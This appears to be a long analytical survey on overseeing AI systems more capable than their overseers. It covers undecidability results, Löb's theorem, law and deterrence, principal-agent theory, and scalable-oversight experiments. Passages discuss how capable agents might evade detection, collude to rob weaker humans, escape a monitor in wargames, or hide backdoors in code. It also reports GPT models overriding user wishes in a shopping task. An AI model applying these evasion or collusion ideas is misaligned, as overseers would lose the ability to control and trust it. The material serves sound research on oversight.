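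A system can run arbitrary programs and still obey a rule, so both sides seem to concede too much here. The seL4 kernel keeps programs apart by controlling which memory each can reach, so nobody has to predict what they will compute or whether they will stop. In HaltHarm, an overseer could let the first step run and remove the operation in the second. This works if harm requires an operation the overseer can identify and lock, such as signing a payment, but not if the harm comes from what people do after reading the program's answer.

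A rule that admits only checkable programs must exclude infinitely many harmless ones. This holds for any checker that always gives an answer and never accepts a harmful program. If it rejected only finitely many harmless programs, somebody could list those exceptions and have a perfect checker, which the theorem rules out. Another program may do the same job as a rejected one in a way that is easier to verify. But nobody knows how to rewrite a large neural network like this, so for now the rule would exclude the most capable systems.

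### Requiring machines to stop

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) accepts that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned with a given standard. It proposes building systems from a finite set of operations already proven aligned, and requiring every system to reach a final state after finitely many steps.

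In theory, a programming language that allows only programs that always stop must leave out some computations that also always stop. Suppose somebody numbers all the programs in such a language. Another computation takes a number *n*, runs program *n* on input *n*, and adds 1 to the result. It always stops, but it differs from every program *n* on the list at input *n*, so nobody can write it in that language. In practice the loss is negligible, because an engineer can attach a counter to any program and halt it after 10³⁰ steps. A computer doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would take about 30,000 years to reach that limit.

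But requiring programs to stop doesn't add much safety either. Take any program *T*, and write another that receives a number *n*, runs *T* for *n* steps, and outputs 1 if *T* has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. This second program always stops. If outputting 1 is harmful, though, deciding whether the second program can ever do harm means deciding whether *T* ever stops, which is the halting problem.

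Limiting the length of the inputs removes the undecidability, because an overseer could in principle try every input, though even at one kilobyte there are far too many to try in practice. A language model with a cap on the length of its replies always stops, because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each word or part of a word, but this hasn't made it possible to prove such models harmless.

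The proposal therefore depends mostly on its other half, building from proven operations. This works when a rule that holds for each operation also holds for any combination of them. For example, if no single transfer can make a balance negative, no series of transfers can. But two $600 purchases may each be acceptable and together break a rule that total spending must stay below $1,000. For rules like this, builders also have to prove that the combination obeys the rule. Building this way also excludes anything that can't be assembled from the proven operations, including abilities that a model acquires in training and that nobody designed.

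### A claim about every bounded check

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that machines that stop don't solve the problem. The paper is a Zenodo preprint with no journal or conference listed, so there is no sign of peer review.

Part of the reply relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. One can in principle check a property of any single finite system by going through every case, but no algorithm can decide, for every property expressible in a standard logical language, whether it holds in *all* finite systems. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a safety guarantee needs to hold in all of them, because a system that modifies itself may turn into any of them. That argument is correct for properties in general, but again a particular property may have an easy proof. For example, the proof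 that transfers never make a balance negative works for any finite number of accounts.

According to the preprint, any bounded verification scheme that accepts correct evidence will also certify some system that is unsafe at every stage of its development. A bounded scheme here checks the system's behaviour on a finite list of inputs at each stage, such as the numbers from 0 to *t* at stage *t*. It accepts correct evidence if it passes every system that behaves properly on the whole list. The proof describes a system that behaves properly on the list and badly on every other input. As the list grows, the system modifies itself to behave properly on the new inputs too, so it passes at every stage while remaining unsafe.

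This argument is sound for testing, but it doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the program or checks a proof about it. Gumbau Mezquita argues that any verifier that finishes in finite time can inspect only part of a system's behaviour, but the proof about bank transfers is a few lines long and covers infinitely many amounts. The construction also assumes that whoever builds the system knows the list of test inputs in advance. A verifier that also tried a few random inputs would almost certainly catch a system that misbehaves on every input outside the list, although it could easily miss one that misbehaves on a single input.

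A second claim in the preprint is that no algorithm can decide whether a system known to be safe now will still be safe after its next modification. The theorem offered as proof doesn't establish this. In the preprint's example, a program is "safe" if it gives an answer for every input, and the modified program answers no input except possibly 0. The modified program is therefore never safe, so an algorithm that always outputs "no" is always right. No algorithm can decide whether the program was safe *before* the modification, but the claim assumes that this is already known.

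Gumbau Mezquita also argues that using one general AI to supervise another only moves the problem up a level, since the supervisor needs a supervisor too. The theorem behind this assumes that every supervisor keeps rewriting itself, so it doesn't apply to a 400-line proof checker, which doesn't rewrite itself.

### What a more capable overseer would gain

These results are not evidence that an overseer must be as intelligent as the agent it oversees. H fails because C does the opposite of whatever H predicts, and this would be true even if H were a superintelligence. As far as anybody knows, physics doesn't allow a machine that can compute more than an ordinary computer with enough time and memory. If that is right, undecidability limits every overseer, however intelligent, and when one fails because of it, there is no reason to expect a more capable one to succeed.

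Undecidability also limits the agent, which has no general way to decide whether its own plans will work. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, a 2026 article, uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any AI system expressive enough for general intelligence will behave in undecidable ways. But a cheap laptop with enough memory can run any program that a superintelligence can, so this kind of expressiveness is very weak evidence of how intelligent a system is.

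However, a more capable overseer can settle more individual cases. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss the "busy beaver", which is the machine that leaves the most marks on a blank tape before stopping, among simple machines with the same number of internal states. There are about 17 trillion machines with five states and two symbols. In 2024 an online group, many of them amateurs, completed a computer-checked proof that no such machine leaves more than 4,098 marks if it stops. For some machines with six states, working out whether they stop would require solving problems about numbers that nobody knows how to solve.

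A better mathematician, human or artificial, may well solve some of them, and the overseer would only have to check the proof.

### The cost of agreeing

Other limits do change with the available resources. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) studies how much communication people and AI systems need to agree on what is good. The model has *N* agents and *M* tasks. Each task has a set of possible situations and an objective that scores every situation from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, with high probability, any two of them differ by at most ε in the score they expect on each task.

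For some objectives and starting beliefs, any method of reaching agreement needs at least on the order of

*M* *N*² log(1/ε)

bits of communication. The size of the set of situations, *D*, doesn't appear in this formula. It appears in a stronger bound for a narrower class of methods, in which each bit can change beliefs only by a limited factor and the agents first construct a shared starting point. If ν, a number between 0 and 1, measures how far apart their initial beliefs are, these methods need at least on the order of

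*M* *N*² (*D*ν + log(1/ε))

bits in the worst case, where *D* is the number of situations in the smallest task.

Suppose ten agents have to agree on a hundred tasks to within 0.01. Leaving out constant factors and using logarithms to base 2, the first bound is 100 × 100 × 6.64, or about 66,000 bits. At 40 bits a second, roughly the rate at which speech conveys information, that takes under half an hour. Now suppose forty yes-or-no facts describe each situation, so *D* is 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, and ν is 0.1. The second bound is then about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bits, which would take nearly 900,000 years at the same rate, and each additional fact would double that time.

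Both bounds are on communication and apply even to agents with unlimited computing power, so replacing the people with more intelligent overseers wouldn't lower them. Nayebi concludes that people should agree on a small number of objectives and concentrate on the situations where safety is most at stake. A security protocol already does something close to this. An overseer enforcing one spending limit doesn't have to share the agent's views about every situation in which money might change hands. The bounds also assume that everyone reports honestly, and they concern agreement, which doesn't guarantee that the agents are right.

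More computing power cannot make the halting problem decidable, but it does help when agents have to learn about one another by sampling. For a broad family of methods, Nayebi shows that two agents whose beliefs differ by only ν may need on the order of 1/ν samples before they exchange a single message. If they disagree only about a hazard with a probability of one in a billion, they may need about a billion samples to discover it. An overseer with a thousand times the computing power could find hazards a thousand times rarer.

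*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem in which the capability gap matters. Under cryptographic assumptions, external filters with less computing power than a model can't detect some of its harmful behaviour.

### Approving a stronger successor

An agent that has to approve a more intelligent successor can't foresee what the successor will do, so it needs an argument that covers all of the successor's actions at once. The obvious argument is that the successor will prove each action safe before taking it.

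Suppose agent A controls the gates of a dam. It reasons in a formal system T, which contains arithmetic and a model of the dam, and it acts only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe. Its owners want to replace it with B, which follows the same rule and uses the same system but finds proofs much faster. A may approve B only if it can prove in T that B's actions will be safe. It knows that B will do something only if T proves the action safe. To finish the argument, A needs T to prove, for every action, that

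if T proves the action is safe, then the action is safe.

This looks trivial to anyone who trusts T. But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that blocks it. Write □P for "T proves P". Löb's theorem is that, for any statement P,

if T proves (□P → P), then T proves P.

So T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only if T can prove P itself. If A could complete its argument for every action, T would prove every action safe, including opening all the gates above a crowded valley, and the test would be useless.

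The proof uses a sentence similar to "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Löb replaced truth with provability. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "if T proves L, then P", which the usual methods for making formal sentences refer to themselves can produce. The proof then has four steps:

1. If T proves L, it also proves "if T proves L, then P". T can check its own proof of L, so it proves "T proves L" as well, and therefore it proves P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □P.
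2. By assumption, T proves □P → P. Together with step 1, this gives □L → P.
3. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L, and it can also prove □L.
4. From □L and □L → P, T proves P.

If P is a falsehood such as "0 = 1", then □P → P means that T is consistent. A consistent T can't prove "0 = 1", so it can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty this creates for self-improving AI and called it the Löbian obstacle. A would have the same trouble using this argument to approve an exact copy of itself, so the obstacle doesn't come from B's superior intelligence.

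One remedy is to give A a stronger system, T plus an axiom that whatever T proves is true. A can then approve a successor that uses T, but that successor can approve only a third agent whose system is weaker still. Each generation can therefore prove less than the last, though the owners presumably wanted it to prove more. If A starts with ten such axioms stacked on top of one another, the approvals end after ten generations.

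Logicians have found systems in which the chain doesn't run out, but some of these have another defect. Suppose an agent has to make sure that a button eventually gets pressed. If it can prove that its successor will make sure of this, it can leave the button alone. The successor can reason in the same way about the next agent, so nobody ever presses the button.

Another approach replaces proof with probability. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI described the logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and gradually improves them. It comes to rely on its own later probabilities, roughly as A would need to rely on B. But the guarantee holds only in the long run and sets no limit on how long that is, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

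People are in a somewhat better position than A, because they don't have to derive all their beliefs from T. An engineer can trust T because mathematicians have used its axioms for a century without finding a contradiction, and can approve B on that basis. Löb's theorem prevents T from certifying itself, but it doesn't make her trust unreasonable. She still needs a reason to believe the model of the dam is right.

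A can also avoid the obstacle by not relying on B's reasoning in general. If B supplies a proof before each action, as in proof-carrying code, A can check the proof and reach the conclusion itself. But A then has to remain in place to check every action, and B can take only actions it can write a proof for. If this is too slow, A can instead prove that a separate controller enforces the 9-metre rule for opening the gates, whatever B decides.

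## Law and incentives among agents of unequal intelligence

Most people could steal a neighbour's bicycle, and nobody has proved that they won't. They refrain because they don't want it or because they expect to lose more than they would gain. If the same were true of agents more intelligent than people, an overseer wouldn't have to foresee their plans or check a proof before each action. It would be enough to make sure that they expected to lose more than they would gain by breaking the rules.

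Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued in 2009 that having a good law that humans and robots share matters more than giving robots the right values. He compared the situation to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree doesn't much care whether the citizens share his values, as long as they are productive and respect his property. Hanson thinks people should want the same from robots far more capable than themselves. If the robots settle their own disputes under the same law that protects humans, people could live comfortably on what they own, even when nobody needs their work.

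### Why the strong might leave the weak alone

The robots could also kill the retired humans and take their property. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson answers this objection by asking why people don't already do the same to retirees or the idle rich. Everybody outside a small group could agree to rob it. But such a robbery is hard to organise, and each one makes the next easier, so the robbers have more reason to fear becoming victims themselves. Hanson made the same point in a 1994 essay on uploads (human minds copied onto computers), using the example that if short people killed all the tall people tonight, the blond people might be next.

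A rough calculation shows how large this fear has to be to deter robbery. Suppose the victims own 10% of all property and the robbers divide it in proportion to what they already have. Each robber becomes one ninth richer, but he loses on average if he also faces more than a 10% chance of losing everything in a later round. In general, robbery pays only if the chance of becoming a later victim is smaller than the first victims' share of the property. If humans own 1% of a robot economy, a risk above 1% makes robbing them unprofitable, even before counting the cost of organising it.

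Hanson's argument has two conditions. The weaker group must be well integrated, so that it hears early about any plan against it, can retaliate or propose other victims, and has trading partners who would suffer from its loss. The robots must also become powerful gradually and peacefully, respecting the law at each step. He points out that violence is more common between separate groups, such as neighbouring nations or masters and slaves, and he warns against treating uploads as property. One reader replied that exterminations have been far from rare in the past two hundred years. The absence of Hanson's conditions explains some of those cases, but the cases also show how much his argument depends on them.

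Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who both worked on AI risk, raised a different objection, that people couldn't negotiate with machines that produce everything more effectively than people do. Hanson replied, in a response reprinted in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, that this worry applies to any descendants with more power and different values and has little to do with intelligence or machines. Older generations, he said, have always faced some version of it. A reader answered that human generations differ over religion or whom to fight, while a machine might want to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computing equipment. Retirees also have an advantage that Hanson's comparison takes for granted, since many of the people who could rob them expect to be old one day.

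### Which supports of law are human

Katja Grace, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, at first doubted that law could protect people from far more powerful machines, but later partly changed her mind. She asked whether the things that keep law stable today apply to agents in general or only to humans.

Two of the incentives that uphold law seem general, and neither requires anyone to be kind. The first is the risk of punishment. Law works as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated in a smaller conflict. Anyone who wants to break that promise has to recruit a majority without alerting people who would punish the attempt, and those he approaches risk punishment just for keeping quiet. The second is the fear of being dominated next.

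Compassion and conformity, which may be peculiar to humans, would stop many people from robbing a powerless minority even if they could do so safely. We can therefore learn little from the security of left-handed people about how much law achieves by itself. Grace suggests looking instead at groups that many people wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals, foreigners at certain times and hated minorities. Societies have often treated these groups terribly. She thinks they usually fared much better than they would have without law, but says she hasn't studied this closely.

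Whether the law can bind powerful agents also depends on how power is distributed. If one agent is stronger than everyone else combined, the others can't restrain it even by uniting. If three agents together are as strong as everyone else combined, they can conspire more easily than millions of people can. But Grace argues that a large population of powerful agents could uphold the law much as people do now, even if humans had almost no power.

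Grace sees the greatest danger in an obvious line between humans and robots. If every robot can tell at a glance who counts as human, each can guess that the others would join an attack, without any incriminating discussion. The robots could also treat the attack as a special case, because no similar line would mark out another group as the next victim. Each robot's chance of being next might then fall far below 1%, and robbing even a very poor human population would be profitable. AI systems that predict one another well would make this worse, as with debaters who collude without communicating. Grace therefore favours a wide range of robots and human–robot mixtures under a single law.

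On this reasoning, law gives weak parties real protection when there are many different powerful agents, but very little if a few similar systems hold most of the power.

### Police, legislators and financiers

Nick Szabo hoped to make computers as secure as encrypted messages, and in *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* he named law as the other subject worth studying. He argued that no philosophy invented from scratch could compete with law, because millions of intelligent people had developed it over more than a millennium and tested it daily on real agents with different values.

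A lawyer in the same 2012 discussion thought Szabo was confusing an abstract institution with the people who run it. Police officers and other individuals enforce the law, and many of them care little about the issues relevant to AI. Law also has something like a security backdoor, because Congress can pass a statute that overrides almost any rule made by the courts. An agent may not need a clever way to violate a rule if it can persuade the legislature to repeal it.

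Another commenter granted that contracts and property rights help to produce wealth, and that law might also steer new kinds of agents if it rewards them for serving the public good. But governments keep changing financial regulations to stop bankers from exploiting state guarantees or creating risks for everyone, and the industry still frequently outmanoeuvres them. Financiers are only human, but they are well-paid specialists who often need to find just one gap in the rules.

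The commenter thought civilian control of armies was a closer comparison, because it restrains a group strong enough to overthrow the government. Developed countries have become much better at this and have fewer coups, but the commenter attributed the improvement more to changes in ideology and technology than to law. This is a problem for Szabo's argument. Soldiers grow up among the citizens they protect and mostly share their beliefs about who should govern, and an AI system might not.

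The main difficulty is enforcing laws on advanced AI. The same commenter said that if people could do this easily, the situation would be fairly manageable, even if the AI's aims were alien to them.

### When a penalty deters

Lampson's condition for when a violation pays also shows when a penalty deters. With *G* for the gain, *p* for the probability of detection and *F* for the penalty, an agent that cares only about its expected gain obeys the rule if

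*p* × *F* ≥ *G*

Greater ingenuity lowers *p*, as it did for the smuggler, and it can also raise *G*. Suppose a trader can make $1 million by breaking a rule, and the regulator detects one violation in four. A fine of at least $4 million deters him. A more capable trader finds violations worth $10 million and hides them so well that the regulator detects only one in a hundred. The fine then has to be at least $1 billion, which is 250 times as much, because *p* has fallen by a factor of 25 and *G* has risen by a factor of 10.

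If the trader's firm is worth only $300 million, it can't pay such a fine. Its expected loss is at most 1% of $300 million, or $3 million, so the violation is still profitable. To deter it, the regulator would have to detect at least one violation in thirty.

Greater ability in the regulated agent can also help the regulator. A firm with brilliant traders may earn enough legally to be worth $3 billion, which makes a billion-dollar fine possible again. Hanson's rich robots would likewise have a lot to lose if law broke down.

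Very large fines are dangerous when the regulator makes mistakes. If it punishes an honest trader with probability *q*, honesty no longer costs nothing, and the condition becomes

(*p* − *q*) × *F* ≥ *G*

If a violator has a 1% chance of being fined (*p*) and an innocent agent has a 0.9% chance (*q*), deterring a $10 million violation takes a fine of $10 billion. If guilty and innocent conduct look exactly the same to the regulator, as with the cat pictures that may contain hidden messages, *p* equals *q* and no fine works.

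### What a better-informed agent can charge

Economists study a similar difficulty in employment. In a principal–agent problem, a principal delegates work to an agent that has different interests and knows or does things the principal can't see. An agency rent is what the agent earns beyond the least it would have accepted for the work.

Suppose a manager can save herself $1,000 worth of effort by neglecting her work. Her employer notices one time in four and can only dismiss her. She has no reason to work hard unless the job is worth at least $4,000 more to her than her best alternative, so that a one in four chance of losing it costs her at least $1,000 on average. That $4,000 is her rent, and it corresponds to *F* in the deterrence condition. If she becomes so good at looking busy that her employer notices only one time in forty, the rent has to rise to $40,000.

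Wei Dai asked why competition wouldn't remove such rents, since other applicants would offer to work for less. In this example, the employer should turn down the cheaper applicant, because she would have less to lose and so would neglect the work. Competition could remove the rent if applicants left a deposit of $4,000, which they would forfeit if the employer caught them neglecting the work. So the outcome depends on both what the principal can see and which punishments are available.

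Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies both the economics of principal–agent problems and the common law of agency to AI systems that carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. But the threat of losing wages can't motivate an AI agent that isn't paid. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson suggest, in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, that computing power could replace wages in principal–agent models if the agent cares about having more of it.

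### Whether the theory covers a weaker principal

Hanson used this theory in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* to criticise Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate. Christiano had described a future in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or a low number of complaints, while people gradually lose influence over where society is going. Hanson took him to mean that more capable agents would take so much, and fail their principals so badly, that people would end up far worse off than before.

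Hanson found no support in the economic literature for the idea that more intelligent agents are harder to control. Agency problems are worse when agents can hide more of what they know and do, when results are noisy, when an agent is hard to replace, and when agents can coordinate. Greater intelligence is not one of these factors. Standard models assume that agents reason perfectly, and the principals in these models typically suffer only modest losses. Hanson gave the example of a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers. He saw no reason to think the child would do worse with more intelligent advisers, and suspected the child would do better.

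Christiano replied that these models also assume a perfectly rational principal. He expects a less capable principal to suffer losses like those caused by missing information. A manager's reports may contain everything her employer needs to know, but they don't help him if he can't work out what they imply. Christiano also thought the child monarch would lose when a neighbouring king got much more intelligent advisers, because to keep up, the child would have to leave more and more decisions to advisers whose reasoning he couldn't follow.

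Hanson answered that only certain kinds of hidden information cause trouble, such as how hard an agent works. He said some models do combine a limited principal with a perfectly rational agent, and they don't produce huge additional rents. In his view, anyone who thinks a gap in intelligence causes large losses should build a model that shows it.

In 2020, Carlier and Davidson looked for models in which the principal is less rational than the agent. After an extensive search and conversations with several contract theorists, they found only two papers. Economists usually study the opposite case, such as a firm that exploits its customers' mistakes. Carlier and Davidson also found that conclusions in this field depend heavily on each model's details, so a result about one kind of contract may not hold for another.

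Nearly all the models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Carlier and Davidson asked the economist Daniel Garrett about a case where this assumption fails, loosely based on an example in a book by the AI researcher Stuart Russell. A principal pays an agent to reduce carbon dioxide and believes that capturing carbon is the only way to do it. The agent knows of a chemical reaction that would also work but would indirectly kill everyone, so the principal has unknowingly offered a reward for killing everyone. Garrett thought economists rarely study such cases because the conclusion is so immediate. The modest losses in the models are therefore weak evidence about agents whose options the principal can't imagine.

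A commenter on Hanson's post pointed out a related limitation, that a model which assumes a perfectly rational principal can't represent someone who hands over control when he shouldn't. A perfectly rational principal can always decline to hire anyone, so on average he never loses by delegating.

Part of the disagreement came from a misunderstanding. Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that he expected AI systems to collect ordinary rents, not unusually high ones. He thought they would become rich as a group and gain influence at humanity's expense, even if people also became richer. He compared this with the rise of China, which he thinks makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless there is a conflict. Economists can use principal–agent theory to estimate how much an agent will earn, but the theory doesn't cover what the agent does with the money. Harm that an agent does with its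 earnings, such as a worker buying a gun with her wages and shooting her employer, isn't an agency rent.

Hanson was unpersuaded by the rest of their argument. In a comment on *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, he said that real employers are often unaware of things too, so if their unawareness caused large failures, economists would have had good reason to model it. Carlier and Davidson agreed that the scenario requires far greater unawareness than people have experienced, and that this counts against the scenario. But they thought a sudden, enormous gap in intelligence would naturally produce such unawareness.

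Hanson is right that a more intelligent agent isn't automatically a worse one, because much depends on what the principal can observe. But this supports delegating to a more intelligent agent only where the principal can understand what he observes and knows roughly what the agent could do. A 2023 study by Phelps and Ranson doesn't settle the matter either. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both overrode their user's wishes in a simple shopping task, and GPT-3.5 responded with more nuance to changes in what each side knew.

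### Who enforces the contract

Most of these models also assume that a court will enforce any contract the parties sign. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if…* that Hanson's case depends entirely on this kind of assumption. People betray those they work for when they can get away with it, and Armstrong doubted that institutions would reliably detect and punish abuses by powerful AI agents.

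Carlier and Davidson think enforcement is plausible while AI systems are about as intelligent as people, or if other powerful AI systems do the enforcing. They add that people would promptly stop using agents they couldn't hold to a contract. One reader was right to doubt "promptly", because an agent that can hide its violations can also hide that nobody is enforcing the contract.

Contracts can sometimes enforce themselves when the parties expect to keep dealing with each other. A baker who cheats a miller, for example, loses next month's flour. Carlier and Davidson doubt that the threat of losing future business would restrain an AI system too powerful for the police or the army to control, because it could copy itself to do the work or deal with other AI systems, and so would need little from its human partners.

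Another reader thought enforcement was the wrong question, because people will probably delegate work to AI by building its motives rather than signing contracts with it. An agent doesn't have to be forced to follow its own motives. This approach removes the need for a court, but people still have to give the agent the right motives, a problem Hanson hoped good law would make less important.

Even an enforceable contract leaves gaps, because nobody can write down what an agent should do in every situation. Human workers fill many of these gaps with shared customs and a sense of what the employer would want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, propose using the economics of incomplete contracts to understand why an AI system's goals may differ from its designers'. *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust* (2024) concludes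 that people should address these problems mainly through institutions that produce and spread useful information, though it doesn't expect such institutions to align machines perfectly with human interests.

Grace nonetheless offers a reason to prefer rules. Organisations can already do things no individual can, and outsiders have great trouble judging their values. An inspector can find out, with some effort, whether a company gave its workers proper toilet breaks, but could hardly establish whether its policy on breaks was the best one by some agreed set of values. A rule gives a weaker party something it can check, but for the same reason an agent may be able to satisfy the rule and still cause harm.

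### Matching pennies against a larger machine

Hanson asked for models in which intelligence makes a difference. Game theory has one for the extreme case of two players with completely opposed interests. In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1991; final version 1993), Ben-Porath asks how much more complicated one player's strategy must be than the other's before that player gains from the other's limitations.

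Each player uses a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state prescribes a move, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next. For example, a two-state machine can cooperate until its opponent cheats, then never cooperate again. Ben-Porath measures a strategy's complexity by the number of states it needs.

In matching pennies, both players show heads or tails at the same time. Suppose the stronger player wins a dollar from the weaker player if the coins match and loses a dollar to it if they differ. If the stronger player could predict the weaker player's move, it would win every time. The weaker player can break even on average in a single round by tossing its coin, because no opponent can predict a fair toss.

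An automaton can't toss coins as it plays, but its owner can choose it at random beforehand. Let the weaker player have *n* states and the stronger one *Q*(*n*), at least as many. Ben-Porath proved that if

log *Q*(*n*) / *n*

tends to 0 as *n* grows, the average result of the endlessly repeated game tends to the value of a single round, which is zero in matching pennies. This covers any *Q*(*n*) that is a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*¹⁰. To keep a lasting advantage, the stronger player's machine has to grow exponentially with the weaker player's.

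In the proof, the weaker player defends itself by tossing a coin *n* times before the game and building a machine that repeats those *n* moves forever. The opponent can only guess the moves during the first pass. By the second pass it has seen the whole sequence, but it can remember only what its current state records.

Suppose *n* is 1,000 and the opponent has a million states. If it starts a pass in a given state, the chance that it correctly predicts at least 60% of 1,000 random tosses is at most about two in a billion. Its earlier observations may have led it to the most useful of its million states, but the chance that it could predict that well from *any* of them is at most a million times larger, or about 0.2%. So the opponent will almost certainly predict fewer than 60% of the tosses, however cleverly its owner designed it.

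A big enough machine can identify its opponent and then exploit it. In matching pennies against an opponent with *n* states, Ben-Porath's construction needs *n*²ⁿ⁺² × 2ⁿ states, which is about 10²⁵ when *n* is 10. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (2020) reduces the number to 2ⁿ multiplied by a fixed power of *n*, partly because the larger machine can play perfectly without learning everything about its opponent. It then wins all but finitely many rounds against every machine with *n* states.

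*Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) examines play near this threshold of 2ⁿ states. With more than 2.001ⁿ states, the stronger player wins almost every round in the long run. With about 1.999ⁿ it still wins nearly all of them, so its advantage is already large below the threshold. How much it can gain when its number of states grows at a slower exponential rate is partly an open question.

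The same results apply to agreements. In a repeated game where both players can gain by cooperating, the threat of retaliation can sustain any feasible arrangement that gives each player at least the payoff it can guarantee itself. If the stronger player's machine is only moderately larger, the weaker player's guarantee barely changes, so it can hold out for the same terms. Once the gap is exponential, as Neyman and Spencer explain, the guarantee falls to what the weaker player could secure if its opponent knew every move in advance, and agreements it could once have refused can become stable.

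### Ten bags and an eleventh hiding place

An exponential gap in states can require little memory. A machine with *b* bits of memory has 2ᵇ states, so a machine with slightly over 1,000 bits can record all of the weaker player's thousand tosses and predict every later pass. A pocket calculator has enough memory to do this. The weaker player's machine needs only about ten bits to track its position in the sequence, because the sequence is fixed in its program.

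A weaker player with a real coin can do better than the theorem implies. If it tosses the coin to choose its move in every round, it breaks even on average, however much memory or intelligence its opponent has. If it has only a short secret key, it can expand the key into a long sequence of moves, but its safety then depends on one-way functions, as in encryption.

This gives the airport guards a way to stop intelligence from lowering *p*. Suppose a smuggler hides his contraband in one of ten bags and a guard can open only one. A clever smuggler will learn any pattern she follows and never be caught, but if she chooses at random, she catches him one time in ten. A smuggler who stands to gain $10,000 then has no reason to try if the penalty is $100,000 or more, even if he is far more intelligent than she is.

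But the guard can't tell whether the penalty is large enough unless she knows what he stands to gain. Ben-Porath's players know all the moves and payoffs from the start, and neither can change them. Randomising also guarantees the weaker player only the value of the game as it stands. If the rules allow the stronger player a move that always wins, the weaker player will lose however it randomises.

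The theorem also concerns an average over infinitely many rounds, which even a million early defeats wouldn't change, but a real conflict may end with the first defeat. Neyman and Spencer note that they haven't determined how long it takes the smarter player to outguess its opponent.

If a guard searches one of ten bags at random, a smuggler who finds an eleventh hiding place reduces her chance of catching him from one in ten to zero. Her random searches deter him only if the airport has already limited him to the ten bags.

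## Experiments with overseers weaker than the systems they check

The airport guard can calculate her chance of catching a smuggler who is limited to ten bags. But nobody can list everything a debater might tell a judge, so researchers have to measure how often a weaker judge gets the right answer. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker overseer supervise a stronger AI system. Researchers usually test these methods by having one AI model check the work of a more capable one.

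Experimenters can score the overseer only if they know the right answers, so they use exam questions, puzzles, and programs that come with tests. They also need an existing system that is stronger than the overseer. These experiments can show which protocol works better on questions somebody can mark, and how success changes with the gap in ability between existing models. Nobody can run them on an agent whose work is too hard for any available marker to judge.

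### Four games between unequal models

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight depends on the size of the gap. They took fourteen language models and had them play four games against one another. In each game one side oversees and the other tries to get past it. From the win rates, they gave every model two Elo ratings per game, one as overseer and one as the overseen. If these ratings are *E*ₒ for the overseer and *E*ₛ for the system it oversees, the overseer wins with probability

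*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ₛ − *E*ₒ)/400))

This is the chess formula, so an overseer rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly killing them. In debate, the judge counts as the overseer and the debaters as the systems it oversees. In backdoor code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects the program. In wargames, one model plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays the monitor trying to stop it, and a third narrates the story and decides whether the AI escaped.

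Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general Elo, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a website where people read two models' answers and vote for the better one. They expected skill at a particular game to depend on general Elo, *g*, in three stages:

- *E*(*g*) = *E*₁ if *g* is at most *g*₁
- *E*(*g*) = *E*₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁) if *g* lies between *g*₁ and *g*₂
- *E*(*g*) = *E*₂ if *g* is at least *g*₂

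Between *g*₁ and *g*₂, each additional point of a model's general Elo adds α points of skill at the game. Below *g*₁ the model is too weak to play at all, and above *g*₂ its skill stops increasing.

They tested this on a counting game in which two players take turns raising a total by 1 to 4, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win, because the opponent has to leave the total between 17 and 20. By the same reasoning, 11, 6 and 1 are also winning totals, so the first player can win by starting with 1. The weakest models wrote programs that played badly. Stronger models wrote steadily better ones, until models found this strategy and the improvement stopped.

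In the four oversight games, the ratings mostly followed straight lines across the models tested, and some lines were nearly flat.

| Game | Ratings as general Elo rises | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | The judge's rises, the debaters' stay level | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Both rise, the villagers' faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Both rise, the overseer's much more slowly | 10.0% |
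| Wargames | The monitor's rises, the escaping AI's stays roughly level | 9.4% |

The percentages in the last column are extrapolations. The fourteen models score between 1,103 and 1,377 points on Chatbot Arena, so no two are 400 points apart, and Engels and colleagues assume that the lines continue. The 51.7% for debate also makes it look much safer than it is, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. A judge who is right 51.7% of the time has learned hardly anything from the debate.

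The slopes are more informative than the percentages because they indicate which side further progress favours. Backdoor code shows the most worrying pattern, since general ability helped the models that hid flaws much more than the models that looked for them. But this slope partly measures programming skill, because the more capable models were better at producing a flaw that worked, not at hiding it. Overseers caught working flaws about as often whether a stronger or a weaker model had written them.

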